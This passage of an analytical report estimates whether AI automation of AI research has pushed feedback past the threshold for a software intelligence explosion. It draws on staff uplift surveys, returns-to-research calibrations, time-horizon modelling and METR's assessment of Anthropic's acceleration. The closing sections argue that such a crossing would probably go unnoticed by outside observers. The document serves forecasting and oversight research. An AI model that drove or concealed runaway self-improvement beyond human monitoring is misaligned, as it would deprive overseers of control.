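For the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 ECI points apart. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so the starting gain is zero. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

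Multiplying the same numbers (0.087 × 6.5) gives a research response, a, of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues don't report this figure, but it allows a comparison with the growth models. With an r of 1, feedback strength is also 0.56. Feedback strength would exceed 1 only if r were above about 1.8. The higher of Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of r for language models is 1.89, just above that level.

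One weakness of this estimate is that Anthropic's staff were describing a fourfold gain from working with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the gain would be only 7 percent per point.

### How much rests on each input

The table below applies the same formula to the lowest and highest rates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list. They don't make these calculations themselves. Research inputs still triple each year in every row.

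| Growth in software efficiency per year | r | Threshold per ECI point | Feedback strength if uplift is fourfold (9% a point) | Feedback strength if uplift is twofold (4% a point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls below 9 percent, and feedback would already have passed one. But if the true uplift is twofold, feedback stays below one in every row. Whether current models have reached the threshold therefore depends on a disputed rate of algorithmic progress and on a staff survey.

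However, the tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. With a capability response of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add about 15 ECI points a year through better software alone. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, even though companies were also using more training compute. So either efficiency has grown more slowly or 6.5 is too high. If efficiency did grow tenfold a year and training compute grew 4.5 times a year, in line with its long-run trend, the capability response would have to be about 3.7. The threshold would then be 13 percent, again above 9 percent.

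The 6.5 figure could also be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. It measures the effect of more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many software gains depend on growing compute. If better software raised capability only half as much as more compute does, the threshold would be about 31 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to use a company's accounts to estimate how much each ECI point adds to its research effort. Older research suggests that one extra point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the value of those extra copies depends on the share of the budget it spends on running AI. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. No company publishes the figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If it were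 10 percent, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. It is the median estimate of how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

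People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought on average that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff do now, and the tools were much weaker.

Respondents may also report how much faster they work instead of how much more valuable their work is. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so the company didn't save four years of research. Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

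In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Even these answers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions, found public examples of work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

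Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates the increase in research output from the amount of code merged rather than from self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that the other half has not sped up. With the two halves weighted equally, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

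This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with AI will spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding far more productive, which would also free much more time for other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast, and total output would be 2.75 times as high. At an elasticity of 2, coding would have to be about five times as fast, and total output would be 2.9 times as high.

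The assumed share of time spent coding matters more. If coding had taken 30 percent of a researcher's time, the gain would be 1.9 times, and at 70 percent it would be 4.3 times.

Extra code can also be less useful than the old code. AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, which would lower Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

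The lowest estimate comes from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood's best guess, with low confidence, was that Anthropic's uplift from AI in April 2026 was 1.55 times. This means that without AI, everyone at the company would have had to work 1.55 times as fast to be equally productive.

Redwood also distinguishes researchers' output from research progress. Faster researchers still have the same chips for experiments, so Redwood gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. A fourfold gain in labour makes research only about 2.15 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that research effort should rise by less than the uplift on human tasks.

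The next table converts these estimates into the calibration's terms, assuming that each gain built up over 16 ECI points. The last column uses Redwood's weight for labour.

| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Gain per ECI point | Research response (a) | Research response with compute for experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | 6% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
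| METR's survey, highest value measure | 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 times | 3% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In the last column, even if the staff poll is right, feedback would exceed 1 only if r were above 3.2, which is near the top of Forethought's range of 1 to 4.

Some of the uplift over this period may come from staff learning to use AI and companies giving it more compute, rather than from better models. But staff surveys also miss some of the feedback. For example, if better software makes experiments cheaper, research speeds up even if no individual works faster.

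### The latest models may add more than the average

The 9 percent is an average over 15 months, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, an average of 9 percent would mean about 17 percent by the end, which is above the threshold. With a twofold uplift, the final figure would be about 9 percent.

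Anthropic's code output suggests a less regular pattern. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. With Kwa's square-root rule and Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, these figures imply that uplift grew by about 12 percent per point between the first two quarters and 5 percent per point between the last two. The 12 percent is probably too high, because that jump came with Mythos Preview, which may have been more than a normal quarter's progress.

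METR's respondents described a slower rise. They put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. On the same trend, the gain rises by about 3 percent per index point in the first year and less than 2 percent in the second.

### Why the result is a slope and not a score

The 15 percent threshold applies to the extra research effort that comes with each additional ECI point, which is the slope of a curve relating research effort to ECI. A regulator therefore can't turn it into an ECI score at which companies must stop. A company with a very high score and a large uplift could remain below the threshold because its next model would add little, while a company with a lower score could be above it.

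Converting the slope into an ECI score requires knowing how the slope changes as AI improves. If the slope is 9 percent now and rises by one percentage point with each ECI point, it will reach 15 percent after six more points, or about five months at the recent pace. If it rises by a quarter of a percentage point each time, it will take 24 points and more than a year and a half. Nobody has the data to choose between these two cases.

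The slope is also hard to measure from one model to the next. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Opus 4.7 scores 155.9 and Opus 4.8 scores 157.7, a gap of 1.8 points instead of one, and their 90 percent intervals overlap. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 made research 20 percent more productive, the slope would be above the threshold with a one-point gap but below it with a 1.8-point gap.

Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds new data. Its *Claude Opus 4.8* page now lists a score of 160, and its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page lists 141. The gap between them has grown from 16 points to 19, so a fourfold uplift now works out to about 7 percent per point. The capability response of 6.5 would also need to be recalculated, because combining the old value with new scores would give the wrong feedback strength. Epoch AI warns that it may also revisit the two models that fix the scale.

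Even an exact score would be only a rough guide to research ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models do better on software engineering tests than their general ECI scores suggest. Two models with the same score could therefore contribute very differently to AI research.

The best model on the index now scores 173, 13 points above Opus 4.8. For the average slope over those 13 points to reach the threshold, the new model would have to raise research effort to roughly five to seven times its level with Opus 4.8, depending on how far the scale has stretched. The calibration doesn't cover these newer models, so it can't show whether they have crossed the threshold.

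### The data that companies could publish

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The paper lists data that AI companies could release to improve the calibration. The table groups the main requests by what they would help estimate.

| Quantity | Data requested from companies |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Training compute for models since 2024, including post-training |
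| Growth in research effort | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority; spending on experiments and on running AI for research; total research spending, with an index of input prices |
| Response of capability to software | Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of model |
| Response of research effort to capability | The share of technical advances that AI produces; the results of AI working alone on real training problems; interviews with staff about where AI is still weak |
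| Economic feedback | Spending on data; revenue over time; how better AI affects the cost of raising money |

Cunningham and colleagues would most like to measure the response of research effort to capability with a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. Trials that compare work with and without AI have become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without it. METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants follow the rules. A trial that compares a newer model with an older one, as METR's fine-tuning pilot did, would avoid part of this problem because everyone could still use AI. It would also come closer to measuring the slope if the two models were far enough apart on the index.

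## How widely does the uncertainty spread the crossing level?

Published estimates of r differ by a factor of about five, and the crossing levels they imply differ by much more. If r is 4, feedback passes one when AI does about a quarter of the research, but if r is 0.83, it doesn't pass one even with full automation. Tadepalli's calibration shows which measurements cause most of this uncertainty.

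### Six inputs

In Tadepalli's model, AI must both become cheaper to run and learn new tasks fast enough. Checking the two conditions takes six numbers.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 times |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 times |
| Growth in METR's time horizon | 6.9 times a year | 4.8 to 10.6 times |
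| Share of horizon growth due to better software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Tail index of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The efficiency returns need only the first two. In continuous growth rates, they are 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the price of running open models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half is split equally among the compute needed to pretrain language models (falling by a factor of 2.7 a year), the compute needed for image recognition (falling by a factor of 2.5 a year), and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found not to depend on scale (only about 9 percent a year).

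These weights are a judgement, and they matter a lot because the result is so close to one. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the scale-independent gains alone would give 0.1. If Tadepalli had left out the scale-independent gains and split their weight between the other two older estimates, the result would have been about 1.24.

Most other estimates of r use training efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the number of automated researchers a company has depends more directly on the cost of running AI than on training efficiency. They add that nobody knows how similar the returns are on the two measures. They also warn that historical data may overstate r for a fixed stock of chips, because some software gains depend on growing compute.

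The periods don't match either. Tadepalli measures staff growth from late 2022, but the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

The capability returns are calculated from staff growth and the other four inputs, and their central value is 3.45. At the central values, better software alone shrinks the share of research that only people can do by about 69 percent a year, more than the roughly 28 percent the model requires.

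The tail index, k, describes how research hours divide between short and long tasks. A high k means that few of the hours are in very long tasks, so each doubling of the time horizon automates more of the remaining work. A doubling automates 60 percent of that work when k is 1.31 and 30 percent when k is 0.52.

Tadepalli estimates k from 96 of METR's tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. The central value of 1.31 comes from only the 15 tasks that took longer than four hours. The same method applied to every task over one hour gives 0.52. The highest value, 1.87, comes from a METR study that asked open-source developers to bring problems that would take two hours or less, so its data probably include no very long tasks.

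### Half the draws, but not a 50 percent chance

Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 200,000 draws, with a random value for every input in each draw. The efficiency returns had a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeded one in 56 percent of draws. The capability returns had a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and exceeded one in 85 percent. Both exceeded one in 49 percent of draws, which resulted in a software intelligence explosion.

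Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent share of draws is not the probability of an explosion. The ranges are meant to span the published evidence, which is too noisy and too old to support a precise probability even if the model is right.

The median of the capability returns in the simulation is 2.01, far below the central estimate of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for k and the elasticity extend further below their central values than above them. Different but equally defensible ranges would have given a different share of draws.

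Tadepalli is more confident in the result that efficiency is probably the weaker of the two conditions. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws.

Measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most. In the simulation, knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent, and the rest comes from how efficiency progress combines with them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

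These percentages apply to whether feedback ends up above one. The tail index accounts for only 2 percent of that uncertainty, but it can matter more than anything else for how capable AI must be when feedback crosses one.

### From r to a time horizon

Tadepalli doesn't calculate a crossing level. The worked example below combines two rules to calculate one, and its results are illustrative, not published estimates.

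The first rule is that feedback passes one when AI's share of research reaches 1/r. The second is Tadepalli's link between that share and the time horizon:

human-only share is proportional to horizon^(−k)

For example, if r is 1.2, AI must do 83 percent of the research, which leaves 17 percent for people. The crossing horizon is then the task length for which longer tasks take up only 17 percent of research hours.

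The example needs several assumptions:

- The research response, a, equals the share of research that AI can do. This means that more work on one task can make up for less on another, which Tadepalli's own model doesn't allow.
- A shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold research back. The values of 3.6 and 1.2, from Forethought, already allow for a fixed supply of chips, but the others don't.
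- The value of r stays the same as AI takes over more of the work, and the different estimates of r measure the same thing.
- An AI can do every task shorter than its 50 percent time horizon and no task that is longer.
- Research hours are spread across task lengths in the same way as the hours in METR's timed tasks, where tasks longer than four hours take up 74 percent of the total.
- The same pattern continues well beyond 18.5 hours, the longest task in the data.

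| r | Share AI must do | Crossing horizon if k is 1.87 | If k is 1.31 | If k is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (top of Forethought's range) | 28% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1.89 (language models, from papers) | 53% | 5 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 1.2 (Forethought's median) | 83% | 9 hours | 12 hours | 70 hours |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 93% | 15 hours | 25 hours | 425 hours |
| 0.83 (chess engine) | Over 100% | Never | Never | Never |

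Lowering r from 3.6 to 1.07 raises the crossing horizon about 6-fold if k is 1.31 and about 100-fold if k is 0.52. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon takes about 11 months to grow 6-fold and almost two and a half years to grow 100-fold.

METR's timed tasks aren't enough to determine which k is right. Tasks longer than eight hours account for 37 percent of the hours, half the share for tasks longer than four hours. k is therefore about 1 between those two lengths, which would make the increase 11-fold.

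The uncertainty in a single estimate of r can cover almost the whole table. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's estimate for reinforcement learning has a 90 percent interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Feedback would pass one at 37 percent automation if r were 2.71, but would never pass one if r were 0.38.

### Why the hours themselves are unreliable

The ratios in this example are more trustworthy than the hours. By the same rule, an AI with a 16-hour horizon could do 88 percent of AI research if k is 1.31, or 64 percent if k is 0.52. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were already close to that length. Yet AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, according to an Anthropic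 figure cited by Chan and colleagues.

Part of the gap may be work that AI could do but that Anthropic still gives to people. Much of the gap probably comes from assuming that METR's tasks resemble real research. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and automatically scorable, and it has found that AI does worse on messier work. A two-hour METR task is one that a new hire with no background knowledge could finish in two hours. AI researchers already know their own code and projects, so two hours of their work is often harder to hand over.

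The time horizon also doesn't sharply separate the tasks an AI can do from those it can't. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI can therefore fail at short research tasks that the rule counts as automated, and a few of these could hold up the rest of the research.

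Error in measuring time horizons adds to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The highest value would then be more than five times the lowest, a spread almost as large as the whole difference between an r of 3.6 and an r of 1.07 when k is 1.31.

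Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The crossing horizons in the example are all above this range, but leading models passed through it after 2023, so the trend since then, which Tadepalli uses, may overstate how fast AI capability grew.

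Longer tasks would help with the 16-hour limit, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled human time. METR's collection has 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and people have successfully completed only five of them under timed conditions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

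### How many draws are already past the crossing?

The next table shows the uncertainty another way, by fixing the level of automation and giving the share of plausible values of r that would put feedback above one. It does this for two distributions of r, and neither distribution's source publishes the resulting figures.

The first distribution is log-normal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It is fitted to Tadepalli's efficiency returns, with a median of 1.07 and a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and leaves out the capability condition. The second distribution comes from Forethought's simulation and spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6. As before, the research response equals the automated share.

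| Share of research automated | Draws past the crossing, Tadepalli | Draws past the crossing, Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 3% | 17% |
| 56% | 12% | 32% |
| 80% | 36% | 48% |
| 90% | 47% | 54% |
| 100% | 56% | 58% |

The two distributions give nearly the same probability that feedback passes one by full automation, but they differ on when it does. At 40 percent automation, Forethought's distribution has about six times as many draws past the crossing as Tadepalli's, because it gives much more weight to high values of r. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. The shape of the distribution is one of the model's rougher assumptions.

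In Tadepalli's column, a tenth of the draws cross by 53 percent automation, a quarter by 70 percent and half by 93 percent, while 44 percent never cross. No single percentage summarizes that spread well. A level low enough to come before nearly every crossing would be far too early in most draws.

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for the period up to May 2026 implies a research response of 0.56, which corresponds to the 56 percent row. If we take that figure at face value, about one draw in eight would already have been past the crossing by then. But the two calibrations measure software in different ways, and the 0.56 comes from a staff survey that probably overstated the gains from AI.

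The table also treats the research response as known, but it is uncertain too. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. Including that uncertainty would spread the draws further.

### Why the level runs off to infinity as r nears one

When feedback passes one, the share of research that people still do is 1 − 1/r, which approaches zero as r approaches one. The share is 50 percent if r is 2, 9 percent if r is 1.1, and 1 percent if r is 1.01.

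Measured as a share, the crossing level can't rise above 100 percent, so the difference between an r of 1.1 and an r of 1.01 looks small. The time horizon has no such limit. Each doubling of the horizon automates only a fixed fraction of the remaining work, so getting rid of the last few percent takes many doublings. Putting the two rules together gives:

crossing horizon is proportional to (r ÷ (r − 1))^(1/k)

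The formula for the crossing horizon has r − 1 in the denominator, so the horizon grows without limit as r falls towards one. Near one, a small error in r therefore causes a large error in the crossing level. With a k of 1.31, an error of 1 percent in r changes the crossing horizon by about 0.9 percent when r is 1.89, but by about 11 percent when r is 1.07. If researchers measured r as 1.07 and the true value was 1.03, the crossing horizon would be about twice what they expected. If the true value was 1.01, it would be more than four times as long, and at 0.99 there would be no crossing. Nobody can measure r nearly that precisely. Tadepalli's 95 percent interval runs from less than half the central estimate to more than twice it.

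Forecasts of dates are also sensitive to r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the Jones law in which improvements arrive at random. In the version without randomness, the time until the equation reaches infinity is inversely proportional to r − 1, other things being equal. With the paper's example values, an r of 1.39 gives about 17 months, while an r of 1.04 would give about 14 years.

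Li and colleagues then treat the strength of the feedback as uncertain, with some chance that it is only just above the threshold. The equation still reaches infinity in every case above the threshold, but the average waiting time is infinite because cases just above the threshold take so long, however unlikely they are. The chance of waiting longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so doubling the time only halves the chance.

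The average crossing horizon is also infinite if k is one or less, as it is at the low end of Tadepalli's range, even when the average includes only the cases in which feedback passes one. If k is 1.31, the average is finite, but a few cases with r just above one still raise it a lot, so the median better describes a typical case.

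## Would anyone notice the crossing as it happened?

Probably no one would notice the crossing as it happened. A company can measure how fast its AI is improving, but feedback strength determines how that pace would change if the company stopped adding chips and staff, and no company does that. In November 2026, METR published the best outside measurement so far, which showed Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. That result fits a feedback strength well below one, but it doesn't rule out a value above one.

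### One speed-up, three possible causes

Suppose three companies each double the pace at which their software improves, then stop adding chips and staff. At the first, new coding tools doubled research effort once, with r at 1 and feedback strength at 0.5. At the second, r is also 1, but feedback strength is exactly 1. At the third, AI does all the research and r is 1.4.

If nobody duplicates effort, then after two more doublings of software efficiency the first company will be back at its old pace, the second will still be at twice its old pace, and the third will have reached three times its old pace. On the day the pace doubled, a measurement of speed would have given the same result at all three. A burst of hiring or a large delivery of chips could also have caused that doubling.

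The companies differ in whether the pace would keep rising if outside inputs were fixed. Observers can't see this difference in real companies because those inputs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### A few percent per doubling

Close to the threshold, the change in pace would be hard to notice even if a company did hold its inputs fixed. With full automation and no duplicated effort (λ = 1), an r of 1.1 raises the pace by about 6.5 percent per doubling of software efficiency, and an r of 0.9 lowers it by about 7.4 percent. If λ is 0.5, the changes are about half as large.

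Suppose progress starts at a rate that would triple efficiency in a year. After twelve months, the rate would be about 11 percent higher if r is 1.1 and about 11 percent lower if r is 0.9. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to measure the rate to within a few percent at both ends of the year. Published estimates of it range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Growth in chips would easily hide the difference. With an r of 0.9, a company could cancel the slowdown by adding 8 percent more chips during each doubling. If its chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, it adds that many in less than four weeks, while the first doubling takes more than seven months.

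The signal gets stronger further from the threshold. An r of 2 would raise the pace by 41 percent per doubling, which would be hard to miss for long. But if feedback strengthens gradually, it will first pass through values near the threshold, where the signal is faint, and a temporary spurt could end before anyone had enough data to recognise it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to watching for such a change. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

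METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

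METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), scores on this index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

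Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the tests.

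METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

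Outsiders can't check that last finding, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. It also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the forecasts for future models. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

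Even the full evidence did not settle the question. Much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold, which concerns pace rather than feedback strength.

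METR dates the change to October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, still almost a year after the change began. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a doubling took that long to establish, a change of 6.5 percent would almost certainly go unnoticed.

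### Did AI cause the doubling?

A one-off improvement in training methods could explain much of it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, argues that this earlier speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

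Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times. nostalgebraist suggests that both may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. Nobody credits the 2024 speed-up to AI doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If nostalgebraist is right, the second doubling is like the case of the new coding tools at the first of the three companies. METR's case for a large AI contribution relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't easily weigh the two explanations.

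Another possibility is a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at released models could argue for this, but the unreleased models make a jump alone implausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump fits quite well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Some of the apparent acceleration would then come from a single increase in model size.

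Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the company's acceleration. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. With Redwood Research's weights for labour and compute, doubling both doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. After accounting for compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

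This matters for feedback strength because extra research compute comes from outside the feedback loop. METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't resolve the objection, because a company can expand its experiments faster than its final training runs.

### What a doubling implies about feedback strength

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, feedback strength could still be well below one. Suppose it is 0.5, and new chips and staff would by themselves improve software by 1 percent. That gain leads to another 0.5 percent through feedback, which leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. As long as outside inputs keep growing steadily, the growth rate of software settles at:

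r × growth rate of outside inputs ÷ (1 − feedback strength)

The table gives the settled pace for several values, then the change in pace if outside inputs stop growing. It assumes that r is 1 and that no effort is duplicated.

| Feedback strength | Settled pace with growing inputs, compared with no feedback | Change in pace per doubling of software after inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −50% |
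| 0.5 | 2 times | −29% |
| 0.67 | 3 times | −21% |
| 0.9 | 10 times | −7% |
| 1.1 | Never settles | +7% |

AI could be making a company's software improve several times faster, and progress could still slow if the company's supply of chips stopped growing. The pace of improvement takes longer to settle as feedback strength approaches one, so an observer would see a gradual climb on both sides of that threshold.

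Applying this to Anthropic requires converting the speed-up in capabilities into a speed-up in software, which Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software progress must have sped up by more than capabilities did. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates a speed-up of two to three times.

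If feedback was negligible before October 2025 and the pace has now settled, a two- to threefold increase in pace implies a feedback strength of 0.5 to 0.67. If feedback strength was already 0.2 before then, the range becomes 0.6 to 0.73. These figures are illustrative and depend mostly on the assumption that the pace has settled. Feedback would be weaker if a one-off gain from reasoning training contributed to the increase, and could be stronger, possibly above one, if the pace is still climbing.

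Staff reports provide a second rough check. Cotra says Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold uplift from internal models, compared with a median of fourfold in the March 2026 poll. At 29 points a year, the index would have risen about 17 points in the seven months between the two reports. A threefold increase over 17 points is about 7 percent per point, less than half the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires. However, the two reports may not be comparable, and Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch AI's.

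Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion from the same assessment. If experiments and labour matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests the uplift may now be about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

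The disagreement is about whether AI's contribution is rising faster than the new pace requires. If it is, the index should curve upwards instead of following a steeper straight line, as long as each point still represents the same percentage gain in software. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's public scores since the break as roughly linear, though sparse and noisy. One year of such data can't rule out a slight curve.

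The index could also miss a crossing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not, for example if capabilities have a hard ceiling. Capabilities would also appear not to accelerate if models had nearly mastered the benchmarks used to measure them. The index could also falsely indicate a crossing, because AI may improve quickly on well-specified tasks while the rest of research proceeds at its old pace.

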